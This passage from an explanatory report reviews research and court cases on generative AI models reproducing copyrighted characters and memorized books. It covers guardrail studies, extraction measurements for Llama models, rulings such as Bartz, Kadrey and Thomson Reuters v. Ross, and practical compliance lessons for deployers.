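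The defence also has to know which character to avoid. That is easy if the user typed "Mario", but if the prompt doesn't name the character, the system must work out who it is. The researchers assumed it could, then tested this on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts. When asked whether each one resembled a copyrighted character, a language model caught 93.7% of the descriptions and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. A search through a database of character descriptions did slightly worse.

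These results are good, but the test was fairly easy. A 60-word description of Mario gives a detector far more information than "videogame, plumber". In a real product, ordinary requests would also vastly outnumber those that evoke a character. If one request in a hundred evoked a character, then out of 10,000 requests the detector would catch about 94 of those 100 and wrongly flag about 330 others. The false flags matter if the company refuses flagged requests, but much less if it only adds a negative prompt, since telling the model to avoid Mario should barely change a picture of a lighthouse.

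DALL·E 3 doesn't accept negative prompts from users, so the team couldn't try the combination on the one commercial system in the study. OpenAI could add them internally, but the paper has no evidence of how well that would work.

The detector's errors also make the low counts less reliable. At 82.5% accuracy, about nine of every 50 verdicts are wrong, which is twice the number of characters that supposedly remained. The difference between 4.33 and 5.67 is therefore too small to mean much. But the drop from about 30 to about 4 is too large to be due to detector error alone, and human judges have since found a similar pattern.

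Those judges worked for Sarna and colleagues at the insurer Munich Re, who used the same 50 characters. On Stable Diffusion 3, people found infringing images for 78% of the characters when the prompt included the name. Rewriting the prompt reduced this to 38%, a negative prompt to 16%, and both together to 10%.

Their version of rewriting replaces the name with ten keywords produced by the Princeton team's method, so the rewritten prompts are indirect anchors. With these prompts, adding the name as a negative prompt cut infringement from 38% to 10% on Stable Diffusion 3, from 32% to 10% on PixArt and from 12% to 4% on Stable Diffusion 2. This is better than the Princeton result for unnamed prompts, possibly because the guidance scale was 7.5 rather than 3, which steered the output more strongly.

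Sarna and colleagues also tried telling the image model to make something original and legally distinct. With the name still in the prompt, the share of characters that appeared fell only from 78% to 72% on Stable Diffusion 3, but from 68% to 6% on the older Stable Diffusion 2. Adding such an instruction to both other defences reduced the share to between 0% and 6%, depending on the model and the wording. However, for some characters, negative prompts left only an empty background.

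### Image models in 2026

In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 image models in March 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Google's Imagen 4 and Nano Banana. They wrote 1,809 prompts for 201 subjects, including characters, celebrities and company logos. Prompts that named the subject produced something recognizable about 50% of the time, compared with 27–28% for prompts that didn't name the subject. The models refused only 7–8% of the prompts without names.

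The strictest systems, Amazon's two models and Runway's Gen-4 Image, refused about 80% of prompts that used names, and nearly all of those that weren't for logos. They refused prompts without names only one-fifth to one-half as often, and recognizable material appeared about as often as it did with names. One of the Amazon models refused 29% of 30-word descriptions and 42% of 60-word ones, perhaps because a longer description has more details that a filter can detect.

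The 27–28% figure probably overstates how often the models drew characters that users didn't ask for. An open vision-language model judged the images. It was 67.7% accurate on a separate test and tended to report protected material that wasn't there. It also counted any recognizable character, celebrity or logo, even if the prompt described a different one. And some "unnamed" prompts make the character obvious, such as the one for Wonder Woman that lists a golden lasso, a tiara and "amazonian armor". Hoag and colleagues work for Sony, which owns many characters, though they publish their method in detail. Even with a generous allowance for error, name filters clearly hadn't solved the problem.

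A team at Alibaba got more encouraging results in *InGuard* (2026), which tested five newer open models. Some of the harmless prompts described lookalikes of five characters, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears" for Doraemon. An automated judge flagged at most 3.2% of the images from any group of harmless prompts, including the lookalikes. The team wrote the lookalike prompts to describe something other than the original character, whereas the Princeton and Sony researchers tried to evoke it. Vague resemblance may therefore be much less risky than a full description, at least for those five characters.

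InGuard itself works inside the image model. It classifies the prompt from the model's own text vectors, and if the prompt names one of the five characters, it alters the vectors to weaken that character. Partway through generation, it also estimates the finished image from the current state $x_t$ and the direction $v$ in which the model is moving:

$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. If a classifier finds a listed character in the estimate, generation stops. The reported safety rate of 97.9–98.8% also covers pornography and gore, so it doesn't measure success on characters alone. The image check is the more promising part for prompts that don't name a character, because it doesn't depend on what the user typed.

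Most newer defences are tested on prompts that name the character, which is the easier problem. *AMCR* (2025) criticizes earlier work for overlooking general prompts that produce Mario without naming him, and the criticism still applies. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) evaluates its method on ten characters, with prompts such as "Full body shot of" followed by the name. *Erase but Preserve* (2026) removes a character by optimizing a text vector for it, which developers can reuse in any image model with the same text encoder. The method also works on the recent Z-Image model, but each character needs its own vector.

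*Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI* (2024) more directly addresses the problem of knowing which character to avoid. Its method uses a vision-language model to spot risky requests, then steers the image model away with a negative prompt. This depends on accurate detection. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven models as detectors of infringing images. They generally found more than 80% of the infringing images, but fewer than 60% of the images they flagged infringed, so blocking every flagged image would block many harmless ones.

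Using cleaner training data may not keep a model from drawing copyrighted characters either. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) got recognizable pictures of SpongeBob from CommonCanvas, a model trained on Creative Commons images. They say that SpongeBob was absent from the training data, but it's hard to be sure, because an openly licensed photo can show him without permission. Either way, a company that trained only on openly licensed pictures would still need to check what its model draws.

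There is much less evidence on video. Disney has sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over characters in its Seedance 2.0 video generator, but an accusation doesn't show how often the model draws them or whether users named them. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) tests a detector on 250 clips made from copyrighted images and 250 made from text alone. It treats the second group as free of copyrighted material because the generator had no reference image, but VideoFusion produced 28 of the 50 characters without one.

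## What do the findings mean for complying with copyright law?

A company can't use either Princeton study to determine whether its model infringes copyright. Wei and colleagues use CoTaEval's similarity metrics to flag risky output but don't treat them as settling the legal question, because courts usually judge infringement case by case. Luxi He and colleagues say that whether a safeguard is good enough depends on the jurisdiction, and warn against treating DETECT and CONS as universal targets. When the studies came out in 2024, most countries did not require takedowns. Courts and regulators have since said more about the legal consequences of a model's output for its maker.

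### Rulings that turned on output

Two federal judges in California ruled on the training of language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users, and the authors didn't allege that any infringing copy had reached a user. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, and wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

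According to the evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's Llama models would reproduce no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even when prompted to regurgitate it. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but he thought the plaintiffs had neglected a potentially winning argument, that the models' output would flood the market with competing works. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* quotes the passage where he says the plaintiffs offered no evidence of this.

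Anthropic's filter seems to have helped by keeping a harder claim out of the case. But neither judge had to decide how well a filter must work, and a plaintiff with examples of regurgitation would raise that question. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper by researchers who extracted books from commercial models, already raises it. According to Authors Alliance, the paper suggests that a developer who fails to secure a model against regurgitation could have a weaker position on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market.

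In their character study, He and colleagues mention that at least one lawsuit had led to damages over generated characters. In February 2024, China's Guangzhou Internet Court awarded 10,000 yuan against an AI service that generated images of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The service had started blocking his name, but related terms still produced him, which is the weakness the character study found in name filters. The court ordered the service to go further, until ordinary prompts about Ultraman no longer produced images of him.

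The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its copyright chapter commit to proportionate technical safeguards against output that reproduces protected training material in an infringing way, and to forbidding infringing uses in their terms. The code doesn't set a similarity threshold that a developer could test against.

### The New York Times and the film studios

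The largest American case about regurgitated text is still undecided. The New York Times alleged in its 2023 complaint that GPT-4 could reproduce large parts of its articles. Its suit is now part of a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Publishers in those cases assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, but the judge hadn't ruled on those motions at the end of October 2026 (PayAuthors, 2026, *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases*).

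The publishers argue that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). If the judge treats the two separately, OpenAI could win on training and still lose on retrieval. CoTaEval, which tests memorization and retrieval separately, would then match a legal distinction as well as a technical one.

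The studios' suits involve characters. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which makes an image generator, in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. All three have also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company, over its video generator. The law firm McKool Smith notes that Disney and Universal's complaint against Midjourney relies on pictures that ordinary users made, such as Shrek as a 1950s greaser, whereas other plaintiffs had relied on prompts written by their lawyers. Those users presumably wanted Shrek, so the complaint is about deliberate requests and is less relevant to the Princeton study's finding that models can produce Mario by accident.

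Midjourney has tried to narrow the case by citing a Supreme Court decision from March 2026 that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. A judge is now considering the file-sharing analogy that *Foundation Models and Fair Use* drew. If the court decides that the user makes the infringing picture, Midjourney's liability depends on what it encouraged, and weak safeguards could be part of the evidence. If the court decides that Midjourney makes the picture, the company's intentions matter much less, because direct infringement doesn't require intent.

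There is no sign of a quick answer, and the lawyers are still collecting evidence. In late September 2026, a magistrate judge approved a procedure under which Midjourney will copy the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its model into storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). An older suit by artists against Stability AI, Midjourney and others won't have its summary judgment hearing until September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

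### Copying that no user sees

A perfect output filter would not have prevented the copyright ruling against ROSS Intelligence, a legal research startup. Its search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which are not protected by copyright. ROSS trained the system on about 25,000 memos in which a contractor had paired legal questions with good and bad answers. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Westlaw, a competing service, write for each opinion. The trial court found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

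On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that ROSS's tool returned only text from existing judicial opinions, so users would not have been shown the headnotes. A similarity test on the tool's output would therefore have found nothing. ROSS's use of the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, and its aim of replacing Westlaw, counted against it.

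The ruling may not extend to chatbots. The court stressed that ROSS's system was not generative, and few chatbots compete so directly with a single source. Still, copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to come up almost immediately in other AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

How a company gets its training data can also create a legal problem that no takedown fixes. Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* favoured Anthropic on training but not on the library of pirated books it had kept. According to McKool Smith, Anthropic settled that claim for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

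### Are the weights themselves a copy?

If the law treats a model's weights as containing a copy of a book, the company may infringe by making or distributing the model, regardless of its filters. Two European courts reached different conclusions on this question in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorized in OpenAI's models were reproductions. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because the model did not store them.

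These rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The model in the Munich case reproduced lyrics nearly word for word, while the model in the London case held no copies, on the evidence before the court. The legal answer may therefore depend heavily on how much of a particular work a particular model has memorized.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For a passage $z$ with a prompt of $a$ tokens and a continuation of $j$ tokens, this is the product of the probabilities of each correct token:

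$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_{1:t-1})$$

Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would complete all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries. They then moved ten characters along and repeated the test through the whole book. A book's coverage at a threshold $\tau$ is the share of its $L$ characters that fall inside at least one continuation with $p_z \geq \tau$:

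$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{L}\,\Big|\bigcup_{z:\,p_z \geq \tau} \mathrm{span}(z)\Big|$$

where $\mathrm{span}(z)$ is the set of characters in the continuation.

The team ran the same test on books published after the Llama models were trained, to check that the models weren't just guessing well. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came within a factor of a trillion of the threshold.

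The next table gives coverage for two books that were in all three models' training data. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta.

| Model | Book | $p_z \geq 1\%$ | $p_z \geq 10\%$ | $p_z \geq 50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
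| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most models had memorized very little of most books. On average, about 0.6% of passages from the book collection were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, in line with the low rates that AI companies cite. But nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* was extractable from that model. It also generated a nearly exact copy of the entire Harry Potter novel from the book's first few words, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case.

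How much text a model appears to have memorized also depends on the test. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The model had also memorized most of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. These results are compatible with the 50-word figure in that case, since the researchers extracted the text in short pieces and gave the model the preceding passage each time. But "no more than 50 words" is a result under particular test conditions, and an expert who tested the model differently could give a court a different number.

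### Two readings of memorization

Copyright owners see these measurements as proof of copying. Cooper and colleagues partly agree, arguing that text that can be extracted must be encoded in the weights, and that Llama 3.1 70B may legally be a derivative work of the Harry Potter novel. They estimate that the model has been downloaded at least a million times, and each download could count as distributing a copy. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, so the total would grow with the number of memorized books. A court could also order a company to destroy the model.

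American judges haven't been receptive to this argument so far. Cooper and colleagues think fair use would also be a strong defence for a model that has memorized a text but produces only non-infringing output. The defence may be weaker for a company that releases its weights, because the model is then the product. A developer can run a filter like BloomScrub on its own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out.

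Commercial models also have this problem. The *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* team fine-tuned three of them and could then extract more than 80% of some books, including single passages of over 460 words, according to Authors Alliance. This is strong evidence that the books were in the weights, though it shows little about how often an ordinary customer receives such text.

OpenAI argues the opposite, citing data on actual use. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one per 830,000 chats, a rate that would produce about 1,200 in a billion chats. The count comes from one side of a lawsuit and depends on what the expert considered verbatim. It might exclude a near-copy with a few changed words, which could still infringe.

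Authors Alliance, a group that supports authors who want their work widely available, thinks memorization and infringement should be treated as separate questions. It argues that a regurgitated passage without the rest of the book doesn't compete with the book, and that courts have sometimes allowed the use of entire works. For example, one publisher reproduced whole Grateful Dead posters in a history of the band and won on fair use. The group also cites law professor Matthew Sag's point that most serious attempts to stop models from retaining protected expression would also limit what else they can learn. In CoTaEval, unlearning removed facts along with the text, which is consistent with that concern.

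The first argument is convincing about storage and the second about harm. A snippet is a poor substitute for a novel, but that defence is much weaker for a short news article, where a few paragraphs may be all the reader wanted. It is also weaker if the model will go on to reproduce the book to the end.

Responsibility may also depend on who extracts the text. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts produce infringing text, and that someone who runs thousands of prompts to get one copy should bear some of the responsibility. In a suit by music publishers, Anthropic has raised a similar concern that a jury won't be able to distinguish output from ordinary users' prompts from output that the publishers' own investigators set out to elicit, according to McKool Smith.

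The variation between books also makes it harder for plaintiffs to bring a class action. A class action needs questions that can be answered for all members together, but whether a model memorized a book has to be determined separately for each book.

### Licensing instead of blocking

A company can also pay for permission to generate what it would otherwise block. Universal Music sued Udio, a music generator, then settled by agreeing to license its music for a new service. Udio's old service would have extra guardrails in the meantime. In December 2025, Disney agreed to let people make videos of more than 200 of its characters with OpenAI's Sora, but the deal lost its purpose when OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora.

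Sag expects something like YouTube's Content ID, which detects copyrighted material in uploads and lets the owner block it or earn money from it. Copyright owners would charge AI companies for permission to switch off particular safeguards. A licence for Elsa wouldn't cover Pikachu, so the company would still have to recognize which character a prompt describes. Authors Alliance thinks the prediction is probably right but dislikes the result, because people would need a company's permission even for private creative uses.

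### Practical lessons for deployers

The two studies don't set out a compliance programme, and no court has endorsed one based on them. The advice below is an inference from their results and from the cases above.

A company should test for near-copies as well as exact ones. The misspelled hurricane article generated with MemFree would pass an exact-match test, and Wei and colleagues warn that filters like MemFree can create a false sense of protection. For images, the company should test prompts that use descriptions as well as names. It should keep results separate for each work, because a low average can hide one book that the model reproduces in full, and that book's author is the one likely to sue. It should also test retrieval separately, particularly while the New York Times case is open.

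The same tests should measure which facts and skills the model loses in the takedown, since losing them makes the product worse without any obvious legal benefit. CoTaEval's factual questions are a starting point, but a company should also check ordinary skills. For example, Wei and colleagues say a model should still be able to write cover letters after a document containing one is blocked.

No single defence did well enough in either study to be used alone. He and colleagues recommend combining prompt rewriting with negative prompts. Adding a check on the finished image also seems sensible. For text, a company could combine careful training, such as removing duplicate copies of books, with a filter on the model's answers. The layers should fail in different ways, because two filters that look for exact matches would both miss the same paraphrase.

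Finally, a company should document which works its system still reproduces, under what kind of prompt, how often, and what it did in response. It should repeat the tests whenever the model or the retrieval system changes. Unlearning in particular needs repeated audits because, as Wei and colleagues note, it can't guarantee that the text won't return.

Such records can also be used against a company in court. In their case against Anthropic, the music publishers quoted a statement in an internal report that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". A company that finds a failure, writes it down and does nothing may be worse off than one that never looked. A record of the repair and the follow-up test would be much easier to defend.
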